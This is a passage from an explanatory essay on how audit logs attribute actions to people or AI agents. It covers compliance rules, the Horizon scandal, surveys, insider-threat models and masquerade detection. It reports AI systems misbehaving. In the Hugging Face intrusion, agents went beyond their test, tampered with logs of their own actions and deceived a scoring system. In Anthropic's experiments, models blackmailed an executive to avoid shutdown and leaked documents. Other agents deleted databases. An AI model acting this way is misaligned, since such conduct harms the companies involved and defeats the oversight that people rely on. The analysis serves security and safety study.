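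Businesses that handle card payments are bound by the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) under their contracts with banks and card companies. Version 4 requires a unique ID for every user and log entries that show the user, the type of event, the time, the origin, whether the action succeeded and what it affected. It allows shared accounts only as an exception, for which the business must document the reason, limit how long the account is used, get management's approval, confirm each person's identity before granting access, and be able to attribute every action to an individual.

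PCI DSS applies nearly the same conditions to system accounts that can be used for interactive login, which it defines as an individual providing credentials to log in to the account directly. This was a sensible way to cover administrators who use a program's account. An AI agent can use a system account much as an administrator would, inspecting the system and deciding what to do next, but no individual has logged in. On a strict reading, the duty to attribute every action to an individual then doesn't apply, even though the agent's commands are as unpredictable as a person's. If the agent works under Maria's login instead, the log entry shows a valid unique ID and may pass an audit, unless the assessor treats her credential as shared with the agent.

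The US rules on health data under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, are shorter and more flexible. Hospitals, insurers and their contractors must "assign a unique name and/or number for identifying and tracking user identity". They must also have a way to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information, but the rules don't list what a record must contain. The rules define a user as "a person or entity with authorized access", so a hospital can give an agent its own name. It is less clear whether the hospital has to. The nurse's name is enough if the agent is only a tool the nurse uses, but if the agent counts as an entity with access, letting it work under the nurse's login gives two users the same name.

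### A common misreading of the EU AI Act

Some compliance guides present Article 12 of the EU's AI Act as requiring every high-risk AI system to log the people involved in its use. *Record-Keeping*, a draft document from the company BAUER GROUP, lists the "identification of the natural persons involved in human oversight" among the minimum requirements for high-risk systems.

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires all high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system once it is in use. This general duty doesn't mention natural persons. The third paragraph does require logs to identify people, but it covers only the remote biometric identification systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, such as software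 that compares faces in a crowd with a database of wanted people.

For remote biometric identification systems, the EU AI Act requires the log to show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who took part in verifying the result. Under Article 14(5), at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The log therefore identifies the people who checked the match, but even for these systems the Act doesn't require it to record whose login the system ran under or who started it.

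Most agents in company systems, including Maria's clean-up agent, are not high-risk under the Act. An agent that screens job applicants probably would be, and would need automatic logs, but Article 12 would not require those logs to identify the recruiter. The rules for systems listed in Annex III have also been postponed to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards were late and that companies had found compliance harder than expected.

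### Horizon: entries the named person did not make

The rules assume that a company's log is accurate, or at least that only a crime could make it inaccurate. Courts in the United Kingdom made the same assumption about Horizon, the Post Office's computerised accounting system, with terrible consequences. Subpostmasters, who run local branches, used Horizon to record sales and cash. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated this as theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

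In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court case Bates v Post Office that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied and supported the Post Office's Horizon system, could insert, edit or delete a branch's transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. The Post Office had maintained for years that nobody could change a branch's transactions from outside. In the older version of Horizon, Fujitsu staff could insert a transaction so that it appeared to come from the branch's own counter. The judge also found that bugs had caused shortfalls, so remote changes may not account for many of them. But because remote changes were possible, an entry that appeared to come from a branch did not prove even that someone there had used a credential.

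Every sale a subpostmaster made was on file, and the Fujitsu staff with the most powerful permissions could alter those sales. Fujitsu's log of these staff might have settled some disputes, but the court heard that for several years it recorded when they logged on and off but not what they did in between. It began recording their actions in July 2015.

A dispute at the Lepton branch in Yorkshire is even closer to the problem of agents acting under a person's login. In 2012 a customer paid a £76.09 phone bill, and the records then showed a reversal of the payment under the subpostmaster's ID. He correctly denied making it. Horizon had lost its connection and reversed the payment automatically as part of its recovery procedure. No one had tampered with anything, because the system was designed to record the reversal under a person's ID. The standard records that the Post Office used in investigations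 didn't distinguish automatic reversals from manual ones, though Fujitsu had more detailed data that did. Helen Rose, who looked into the case for the Post Office, warned in a 2013 report that people could misinterpret the same data in prosecutions.

The subpostmasters were also at a legal disadvantage, because courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the older version of Horizon could produce errors, while the organisation continued to treat Horizon's data as accurate. Parliament had quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

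An employee who blames an AI agent may be in a better position than the subpostmasters were, since she often has the agent's transcript, but her employer can object that she could have edited it. One remedy is a hash chain. A program computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each entry together with the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. If someone later changes an entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. If the company sends a copy of the latest hash to a separate system every few minutes, neither Maria nor an administrator can rewrite older entries without leaving a mismatch. The method protects an entry only from the moment the program writes it, so a hash chain would have preserved the false record of the Lepton reversal unchanged.

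### Copilot: access without an entry

An audit log can also lack an entry for something that happened. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's documents and emails. When it reads a file for someone, the company's audit log is supposed to record the access. In August 2025 Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, reported that in some circumstances Copilot had summarised a file without the access being logged. Microsoft fixed the fault that month but issued no general notice to customers, on the grounds that they did not need to install anything.

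Customers had reason to want to know about the fault, because companies use audit logs to show that something didn't happen, such as that a departing salesman never opened the customer list or that nobody outside a ward read a patient's file. A log can show this only if it is complete. A company that relied on its Copilot records from before the correction could not tell from the log which accesses were missing, and one that had never heard of the fault would have no reason to check whether any were.

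The episode also shows how attribution can fail when an assistant acts as an intermediary. If an employee opens a file directly, the file service can record the access as it provides the contents. An assistant that finds and reads the file for her may instead use a search index or a stored copy, so she could see the contents without a log entry unless the assistant's developers make sure that each such route produces one.

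### Hugging Face: a detailed log and no name

In July 2026, investigators at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had plenty of log entries about an intruder but could not tell whose intruder it was.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out an entire intrusion, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. The company used its own AI agents to reconstruct the sequence from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The events showed that software had acted and roughly what it had done, but not which model was behind the agents. Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial provider's model or running a freely available one.

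The answer came from OpenAI, which at first did not know it was involved. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company asked Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity connected with an internal test of its models' hacking abilities, but nothing in the alert linked it to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and told Hugging Face.

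Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own incident. It had also found the same outside account and the hostname (the name that identifies a machine on a network) of an OpenAI server. By the end of the day, OpenAI had concluded that its agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement and more than a week after the intrusion.

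No single log was enough to identify the agents' owner. Hugging Face had the hostname and the account, but a hostname on its own is weak proof, since an intruder can use or imitate someone else's machine. OpenAI had the agents' files and an alert that meant little on its own. The combined evidence was convincing because two organisations had independently recorded the same credentials, account and server, which would be very hard to explain by chance. This kind of matching depends on the other party looking for evidence and being willing to share it. If OpenAI had missed the alert on 19 July, or kept quiet about what it found, Hugging Face might have taken much longer to identify the intruder, despite having a good record of the intruder's actions.

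Even then, only a company had been identified. OpenAI said the agents' actions were an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. No employee had ordered them to enter Hugging Face's systems, so asking which person acted would not have produced an answer.

OpenAI had transcripts that included the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked, which Hugging Face's log could not supply. It gave around 1,300 of these transcripts to METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. According to Forlini's (2026) summary of their conclusions in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the transcripts indicated that the agents could already produce answers to the test and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could make those answers look legitimate. Many people had assumed that the agents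 wanted the answers, and a log of actions alone would have fitted either explanation.

However, METR and Redwood also found that the agents had put considerable effort into deceiving the scoring system by tampering with the logs of their own actions. A company that relies on an agent's transcript to work out what the agent was trying to do should therefore keep the transcript where the agent can't change it.

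### Surveys on telling agents from people

In the survey that Baron reported, 32% of respondents said their organisation could "very clearly" distinguish an AI agent's actions from a person's, and 68% said it could not. The 68% includes organisations that could distinguish them fairly well, but many articles about AI agents repeat the figure as the share of organisations that cannot tell the two apart.

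The survey asked IT and security professionals for their opinion of what their organisations could do, but its result has been made to sound more alarming as it has been repeated. The Cloud Security Alliance's own press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), left the word "very" out of its headline. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* changed the organisations to workers, whom the survey had not counted. *You Can’t Audit What You Can’t Attribute*, a newsletter from the security company Kiteworks, presented the result as a finding about audit logs and added that "the logs don't support it", although nobody had inspected any logs.

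In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or initiator. Only 25% agreed strongly, which is close to the 32% who said they could distinguish agents from people very clearly. It would be just as accurate, and more reassuring, to report that more than two-thirds of organisations say they can trace what their agents do.

Three other surveys covered related questions. In an earlier survey, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) asked whether organisations could trace agents' actions. Stevenson, in *97% of Enterprises Expect a Major AI Agent Security Incident*, asked about proof after an incident. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported on organisations' ability to audit agents, and Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, gave more details of the same survey.

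| Reported by | Result | Sample | Paid for by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron | 32% can "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Aembit |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 28% can reliably trace agents' actions "to a human or system" across all environments | 285 IT and security professionals, September and October 2025 | Strata Identity |
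| Stevenson | 26% are "very confident" they could definitively prove that an agent caused an incident | 300 leaders in security, fraud, identity and AI, February 2026 | Arkose Labs |
| Zorz | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets, published October 2026 | Illumio |

All four sponsors sell security products, and both Aembit and Strata helped write the questions. This may explain why each headline figure is the share of organisations that met a demanding standard ("very clearly", "across all environments", "every action"), though it doesn't make the answers false. The samples are also small. Baron's 228 responses came from professionals willing to take an online survey, and even a random sample of that many organisations would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

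The survey question was about tracing actions to a human or a system, but Strata later misstated the result, writing that only 28% could trace them "back to a human sponsor". An organisation that can trace a deletion to db_maint has traced it to a system, but may still not know which person was behind it. The share that can trace actions to a person may therefore be lower than 28%. In the same survey, 84% doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour. Strata also reports that just under half were "somewhat confident" of passing, so the 84% apparently includes people who thought they probably would.

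Illumio's survey is the most informative of the four because it asked the same people both a general question and a specific one. Zorz reports that 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action. At least 35% therefore believed they had a good view of their agents but knew it was incomplete. One likely reason it is incomplete is that some organizations treat agents exactly as they treat human identities, as a quarter of the security executives in Okta's survey do. If an agent uses an ordinary staff account, the log may record all its actions without showing that an agent performed them.

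These surveys measure confidence, but a company could easily test whether its security team can tell employees' actions from agents' actions. Employees could type 100 harmless commands and agents could run another 100, and the team would then sort the 200 log entries by who acted, without seeing the transcripts. Guessing would get about half of them right. A team whose agents have their own accounts should get nearly all of them right, while one whose agents work under staff logins would have to rely on clues such as typing speed and the time of day.

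## Insiders, impostors and agents

Long before AI agents existed, security teams were looking for clues of this kind to catch people who misuse an employer's systems. They have mostly worried about insiders, who have legitimate access and could use it to do harm, and masqueraders, who use another person's account while appearing to be that person. An agent that runs under Tom's login has something in common with each, which matters because companies catch and restrain insiders and masqueraders differently.

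### Who counts as an insider

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, whose CERT programme has studied insiders for many years, defines insider threat as the risk that "an individual who has or had authorized access" will use it in a way that harms the organisation, on purpose or not. The definition includes a former employee whose account still works. The university's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) lists accidental disclosure alongside fraud, sabotage and espionage. An agent is not an individual in the ordinary sense, so the insider here is Tom. If his agent drops a table by mistake, that is an unintentional misuse of his access.

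In *Defining the Insider Threat*, Bishop and Gates describe an insider broadly, as a "trusted entity that is given the power to violate one or more rules" of a security policy. They treat insider status as a matter of degree that depends on the resource. If a company worries about printed documents leaving the building, the janitor is an insider and an employee who works from home is not. To decide whom to watch, the company ranks sets of access rights by the damage their misuse could do, then identifies who holds the highest-ranked sets.

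This suits agents well. Tom's agent is an insider with respect to everything his login can reach, or only his project folder if he runs it in a well-made sandbox. The word "trusted" is harder to apply. The company decided to trust Tom, and the agent got the same access because he started it on his laptop.

The lack of an obvious motive doesn't disqualify an AI agent from being an insider. NPSA, the British government's authority on protective security, reviewed the literature and found that most definitions of an insider require access but not malice. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also includes harm that insiders do unwittingly.

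### Malicious, careless or compromised

Security staff usually sort insiders into three kinds. Malicious insiders abuse their access on purpose, careless ones make mistakes, and compromised ones have lost control of an account or device to an outsider. In *Security Experts Discuss CISA’s Insider Threat Guide Updates* (Alger, 2026), an executive at the security company BeyondTrust gives this list and counts AI agents with delegated privileges as insiders.

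The PocketOS deletion looks like carelessness, since the agent tried a destructive fix during a routine task without checking. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email is closer to a compromised insider, although the attacker hasn't stolen a password or taken over a device. The malicious category is the most doubtful fit for agents, because it requires intent, and the main evidence that agents have anything like intent comes from laboratory tests.

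If Tom turns off the prompts and his agent deletes a database, his company could attribute the incident to a careless employee or a faulty agent. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security company Trellix. Of these officers, 78% included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. On average, they attributed 43% of insider incidents to carelessness by staff and other trusted users, 29% to deliberate abuse by these users, and 28% to AI or autonomous systems. These shares add up to 100%, so each incident apparently went into one category, although an incident in which an engineer gives an agent too much freedom belongs in two. The 28% therefore depends partly on whether officers blamed the person or the agent in such cases.

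### Looking for impostors in command histories

An agent on Tom's login is in one respect more like a masquerader than an insider, because Tom doesn't issue the commands recorded under his name. Unlike a masquerader, the agent has the account holder's permission, since Tom started it and gave it work. A detector that analyzes only the commands cannot identify that permission, so research on catching masqueraders is a good guide to how it will respond to an agent.

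In the classic experiment, described in *Computer Intrusion*, Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001) recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 users of UNIX, an operating system controlled largely by typing. To protect privacy, the researchers kept the names of the commands but not the files or options that went with them. The histories mixed human and machine actions, because when a user ran a script, the system recorded every command inside it.

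The researchers picked 50 users at random as targets and used the other 20 as impostors. They cut each target's history into 150 blocks of 100 commands and left the first 50 blocks clean, so that a detector could learn how the user normally worked. They inserted blocks from the impostors among the remaining blocks. An impostor had a 1% chance of appearing after each clean block and, once there, an 80% chance of staying for another block. The analysts did not know where the impostors were.

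The impostors were ordinary users doing ordinary work, which made them harder to spot than a thief hunting for passwords. Schonlau and colleagues tried six methods. One, called uniqueness, looks for commands that are new for the user and rare among everyone else. It caught 39.4% of the impostors' blocks and raised false alarms on 1.4% of the clean ones. Another, based on which command followed which, caught 69.3% but raised false alarms on 6.7%. Four of the methods were meant to keep false alarms to 1%, but all four exceeded that rate.

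In 2002, Roy Maxion and Tahlia Townsend of Carnegie Mellon tried a different method, naive Bayes, on the same data. It estimates how often Tom uses each command, then multiplies the probabilities to find how likely he would be to produce a given block:

P(block | Tom) = P(c₁ | Tom) × P(c₂ | Tom) × … × P(c₁₀₀ | Tom)

Here c₁ to c₁₀₀ are the commands in the block. The detector raises an alarm if the block is much more likely under other users' habits than under Tom's. The method is called "naive" because it ignores the order of the commands. It still caught 61.5% of the impostors' blocks, with false alarms on 1.3% of the clean ones. That is 56% more of the impostors' blocks than uniqueness caught at about the same false-alarm rate.

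Later researchers at Columbia University tried to detect impostors by how their behavior differs from that of a computer's owner, such as searching more widely for files. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach* reports that this method caught every masquerader with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. The researchers used their own data from Windows computers, so the result can't be compared directly with the UNIX results. The method may also flag coding agents as impostors, since they often begin a task by searching through files they have never seen.

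### False alarms at a firm of 1,000 developers

A false-alarm rate of 1.3% sounds low, but it applies to every block. Suppose a firm has 1,000 developers and its systems record 200 commands a day from each. (At that pace, a user in the 2001 experiment would have taken 75 working days to produce 15,000 commands.) The firm has 2,000 blocks to check every day. Suppose also that an impostor spends one day in one developer's account and produces two of those blocks. With Maxion and Townsend's rates, the firm can expect:

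false alarms = 1,998 × 0.013 ≈ 26

true alarms = 2 × 0.615 ≈ 1.2

About one alarm in 22 is real. If an analyst spends 15 minutes on each alarm, the false ones take six and a half hours, which is tedious but possible.

Suppose the developers run agents under their own logins and the number of commands rises tenfold, while the impostor still produces two blocks. If the false-alarm rate stays the same, there will be 260 false alarms a day, or 65 hours of work, and about one alarm in 210 will be real.

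Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that an agent's commands look like the developer's own. A working detector should detect that they differ. Of the 20,000 blocks, 18,000 would come from agents. If the detector flagged these as often as human impostors' blocks, it would raise about 11,070 more alarms.

| | No agents | Agents that resemble their users | Agents that resemble impostors |
|---|---|---|---|
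| Blocks per day | 2,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Alarms not caused by the impostor | 26 | 260 | About 11,100 |
| Share of alarms caused by the impostor | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.01% |

The firm could get back to 26 false alarms a day in the middle column by making the detector less sensitive, which would mean a false-alarm rate of 0.13%. But Schonlau and colleagues found that their best methods missed about 70% of the impostors' blocks even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and they would miss more at a lower rate.

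### How agents change what is normal

The uniqueness method shows how agents can first cause too many alarms and then too few. When a block contains a command that the user has never given before, each use of it adds this amount to the block's score:

(1 − number of users who have given the command / number of users) / number of commands in the block

Familiar commands lower the score, and the detector raises an alarm if the total exceeds 0.2319. Suppose that in one block of 100 commands, Tom's agent enters 30 that Tom has never used and that only five of 50 developers have used. Those 30 commands add 30 × (1 − 5/50) / 100 = 0.27 to the score, which is enough for an alarm unless the other commands lower the total sufficiently.

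A year later, all 50 developers have agents that use those commands. The expression in brackets is now 1 − 50/50, or zero, so the commands add nothing, even when a thief uses them. The company could update Tom's profile to include his agent's habits, but the broader profile would also cover more of what an impostor might do.

Agents can also set off rules that security companies wrote for intruders. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes a week of data from customers' Windows computers in June 2026. In one case, the coding agent Codex tried to download an installer for the programming language Python from its official website. When Sophos' software blocked the download utility, the agent tried variations and then switched to another utility. The software blocked that too, because intruders use both utilities and typically switch methods after a failure. In another case, Claude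 Code started a browser tool that decrypted stored browser credentials, almost certainly to automate a harmless session.

Sophos concludes that some of its rules need adjusting for known agents, but others should keep firing because the action is risky whoever performs it. That seems right, because a program that decrypts stored passwords deserves attention even if Tom asked for it. The data show how the confusion arises, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens because the company did not say what share of agents set off a rule.

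*Rising From the Ashes* (2026) says that behaviour-based detection already produces far more false positives than analysts can review, partly because people's normal behaviour changes and a detector trained at one company rarely works at another. It proposes using AI agents to read each user's activity and explain why an event looks suspicious. This might shorten the 15 minutes in the calculation above, but the company would then need to know how often the agents dismiss a real intruder.

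TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* argues that agents need their own behavioural baselines. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* that many security teams are struggling to establish one. An agent that switches from tidying a database to writing a report has changed its behaviour completely without doing anything wrong. When the agent uses Tom's login, the company must also work out which commands were the agent's before it can compute a separate baseline for the agent.

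### Telling agents from people by what they do

Researchers can now tell agents from people on web pages almost perfectly, at least under test conditions. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Seven browsing agents and 56 students used it to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. A classifier trained on 50 features of this behaviour reached an F1 score of 0.999 out of 1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Some agents pasted whole passages of text. Others typed with average gaps of less than 10 milliseconds between keys, while the students were much slower and less regular. In a separate test, Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the seven agents.

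The actions can even reveal which model runs an agent. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) reports identifying which of 14 models was driving a browser agent, with an F1 score of up to 0.96. A similar method might have helped investigators at Hugging Face, who had a detailed log but didn't know which model had produced it, although their intruder wasn't clicking through web pages.

These results may not last. One of the agents, Claude for Chrome, normally filled in text fields all at once but typed key by key when instructed to. Wang and colleagues expect that future agents may behave more like people. A more basic problem for access control is that a database server receives only the finished command, without the pauses and corrections made while typing it.

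The work that agents leave behind is harder to identify. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, collected 7.8 million commits (saved sets of code changes) from 1,226 projects and removed labels that named an agent. Given one commit by an agent and one by a person, their best detector scored the agent's commit higher about 86% of the time. Most of the signal came from the size of the change and the length of the message describing it. In a typical project, Claude Code's messages were 73 words long, compared with ten for people's.

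That performance looks much worse in practice, for the same reason that the firm of 1,000 developers had so many false alarms. Agents had made only 5.9% of the commits in the test, and at most 33% of the commits that the detectors flagged were labelled as agents' work. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted a commit as human if it had no sign of an agent, and some developers remove the signs. But a manager could hardly confront Tom over a flag that is wrong about two times in three. Detection also got worse over time for Copilot and was weak for agents missing from the training data. Horikawa and colleagues recommend using such detectors to choose which commits to review, but say that they cannot replace a label recorded when the agent makes the commit.

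### *Agentic Misalignment* and the malicious insider

Comparisons between AI models and insiders became common after June 2025, when Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs Could Be Insider Threats*. In the experiments, 16 models from several developers handled email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down and replace it at five o'clock. The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its assigned goal conflicted with the company's new plans.

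Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a second scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. Telling the models not to do these things reduced the behaviour but did not stop it. Anthropic compared the models to a trusted employee who turns against the company, but said it knew of no such case in real use.

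The scenario's designers acknowledged that it was contrived. It ruled out most harmless options and put the compromising email where the model was bound to find it, so a model might have taken the affair as a hint about what to do. In July 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised studies of AI scheming more generally for relying on anecdotes and describing models in terms of human motives. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test. This difference makes the overall rates harder to interpret. It suggests that the model was not simply playing along with an obvious fiction, though what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

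Later models did much better. Anthropic found almost none of this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. But the model's responses often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, and when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with suspecting a test, misbehaviour rose in some tests. It is hard to say how much of the improvement in these scenarios would carry over to an office.

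*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes further than Anthropic and calls the analogy with human insiders "precise". It argues that the most dangerous insiders have sincerely adopted a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals, so they pass every audit until conditions change. It adds that no evaluation before deployment can detect an agent like this, which is true only because the survey defines such agents as undetectable. An evaluation may still catch many agents with bad tendencies, and the agents that deleted data at PocketOS and elsewhere did not need a hidden goal to do so.

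### Which insider safeguards work on an agent

Companies already have programmes for managing insider risk, and the comparison would be worth having if those programmes worked on agents too.

| Safeguard | With an employee | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits the damage an employee can do | Works the same way, and matters more because agents try more routes |
| Monitoring | Colleagues and security staff notice odd behaviour | Works if the log separates the agent from its user |
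| Background check | Covers one person's history | Tests of a model cover every copy, but only in the conditions tested |
| Deterrence | Fear of dismissal or prosecution | No reliable equivalent |
| Loyalty | Grows from fair treatment and shared interests | Depends on training and instructions |
| Leaving procedure | Closes the account | Works, if somebody knows which keys the agent has |

Of the controls used against insider threats, least privilege is the easiest to apply to agents because it doesn't depend on character. Monitoring is harder to apply because the warning signs are different. An employee who plans to steal data may have debts or a grievance that a colleague could notice. An agent has no personal life to provide such signs, but it often leaves a transcript, which few employees do.

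A background check is partly a prediction that people will keep behaving as they have before. Tests of a model serve a similar purpose and are in some ways better, because a company can put the same model through a thousand trials. But if the tests miss a fault, every agent that runs on the model has it. The agents could then all make the same mistake at once, which a firm doesn't expect of 1,000 human developers.

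The comparison between agents and employees is weakest on deterrence. The threat of dismissal works on employees because they can foresee losing something they value. In Anthropic's experiments, the threat of replacement helped provoke the blackmail. This contrived test gives no reason to think that threatening agents would help, though it also does not show that they fear dismissal.

The SEI recommends that companies combine traditional controls with "positive deterrence", which means treating staff in ways that make them less inclined to do harm. An agent has no salary or career to improve, but one part of the idea may carry over. In a 2025 study, Francesca Gomez added measures borrowed from insider-risk programmes to Anthropic's blackmail scenario. Across ten models, a channel for raising a concern, with a guaranteed pause and an independent review, cut the average rate of blackmail from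 39% to about 1%. The scenario was as artificial as before, and the channel gave the models a harmless way out that the original had lacked. Even so, it is easy to give an agent a way to report problems, and the agent at PocketOS would have done no damage if it had stopped to report the credential mismatch.

### Should companies call an agent an insider?

The best reason to call AI agents insiders is to remind managers that a valid login is not a sign of safety. Schuett (2026) makes this case in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, arguing that traditional controls are not enough for software that can improvise with legitimate credentials. Calling agents insiders also places them in an existing insider-risk programme, with a budget and staff who already ask what each insider can access. CISA revised its guide for such programmes on 9 September 2026 and added guidance on artificial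 intelligence, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

*AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* (Cosgrove, 2026) takes the opposing view. On this view, if an agent can do damage only because its user had too much access, the company should reduce the user's access, and calling the agent a new kind of insider doesn't help explain the problem. Amazon made much the same argument about the Cost Explorer outage. The weakness in both arguments is that agents are more likely to try permissions that employees leave unused.

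A more practical objection is that people apply the label to almost anything an agent does. Pogorelec's article on the Trellix survey cites two serious incidents, the intrusion at Hugging Face and an agent's access to non-public files on an Australian government Medicare portal in June 2026. Neither victim had given the agent access to what it reached. By Bishop and Gates's test, the agents were outsiders to the victims, even if they were insiders at the companies that ran them. Applying least privilege to an organization's own agents does not keep out agents run by others.

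The label can also draw attention away from people. The most common insider is still a careless employee, and AI gives employees new ways to be careless. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes that CISA's acting director, not an AI agent, uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception to the rules.

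Treating an agent as an insider makes sense when deciding what it may access, because definitions of an insider and the best safeguards both depend on access. The comparison is much less helpful after an accident. An investigator who suspects Tom would interview him about his motives. One who suspects his agent would learn more by restoring a copy of the database, giving the same model the same instructions a hundred times, and counting how often it drops the table.

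## Service accounts and other non-human identities

A company can end an agent's access only if somebody knows which keys the agent has. Companies had trouble keeping track of ordinary programs' keys long before agents existed. NIST advises giving every agent its own identity, but each new account adds to the large number of software accounts that many companies have lost track of.

### The life of one account

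Suppose the mail-order company's database has an account called ship_sync. Priya asked for it in March 2021 so that a program could send new orders to a delivery firm and write tracking numbers back. The program had to read one table and write to another. Working out the exact permissions would have taken an afternoon, so the administrator made the account the owner of every table related to orders.

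Priya put the password in the program's configuration file. Later she copied it to the test server and into a chat message for a colleague who was covering her holiday. In 2022 another developer used the same password for a monthly sales report, because getting a new account would have taken two weeks. Priya changed teams in 2023, though the register still names her as the owner. A year later the company switched delivery firms and turned the program off. It kept the account because something was still logging in with it and nobody remembered the sales report. The report ended in 2025. The company has had no use for ship_sync since then, but the account's password still gives access to the database.

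Each of these people had a sensible reason for what they did, but the account had no end date. When Priya resigns, the personnel department will tell the administrators to close her own account, but no department is told when a program is no longer useful. Okta's *Are you AI-ready?* describes the same gap, in which a company may deactivate a departing employee's account but overlook the service accounts, keys and scripts that employee created.

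An administrator who suspects that ship_sync is no longer used can disable it for a week and wait for complaints. This will reveal a daily job that still needs the account but miss one that runs only at the end of the year. Leaving the account alone is also safer for the administrator, since colleagues notice a broken payroll run immediately and may never notice an unused account.

These accounts multiply because each connection between two systems tends to need one. If the company has 40 applications and each exchanges data with three others, there are 60 connections. If each connection has one account for testing and one for live use, the company has 120 service accounts and perhaps 200 people.

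### Keys in public code

Some copies of a key end up where anyone can read them. In 2019 Michael Meli, Matthew McNiece and Bradley Reaves of North Carolina State University published a study of such keys in public projects on GitHub. They searched new files for nearly six months as developers published them, as well as a snapshot of about 13% of the site's open-source projects. They looked only for private cryptographic keys and the keys of 11 well-known platforms, which have a recognisable format. This narrow search missed ordinary passwords, but the keys it found were probably real. They found keys in more than 100,000 projects, and thousands of new keys every day. About four in five were still there two weeks later.

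The largest current count of leaked secrets comes from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, which sells software that finds leaked secrets and manages non-human identities. GitGuardian scanned 1.94 billion public commits from 2025 and found 28.65 million new secrets, 34% more than in 2024 and the largest yearly rise it has recorded. It reprocessed its data back to 2021 with an improved filter for false positives, so the years are comparable.

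The record total is less alarming given how much more code developers published. The number of commits rose by 43%, faster than the number of secrets, so the rate fell from about 15.7 secrets per 1,000 commits to 14.8. If anything, developers were slightly more careful than before.

GitGuardian retested leaked credentials that it had confirmed as working in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. One of its headlines applies the 64% figure to all secrets leaked in 2022, which is a much larger group. Owners had disabled only about 9% of the surviving credentials in a year, and at that pace half of the rest would still work in the early 2030s. GitGuardian blames the difficulty of replacing a key that people have copied into several projects and build systems. Anything that still uses the old key will stop working, so many teams do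 nothing.

GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It also found that 28% of the incidents it recorded originated entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where Priya's chat message would be.

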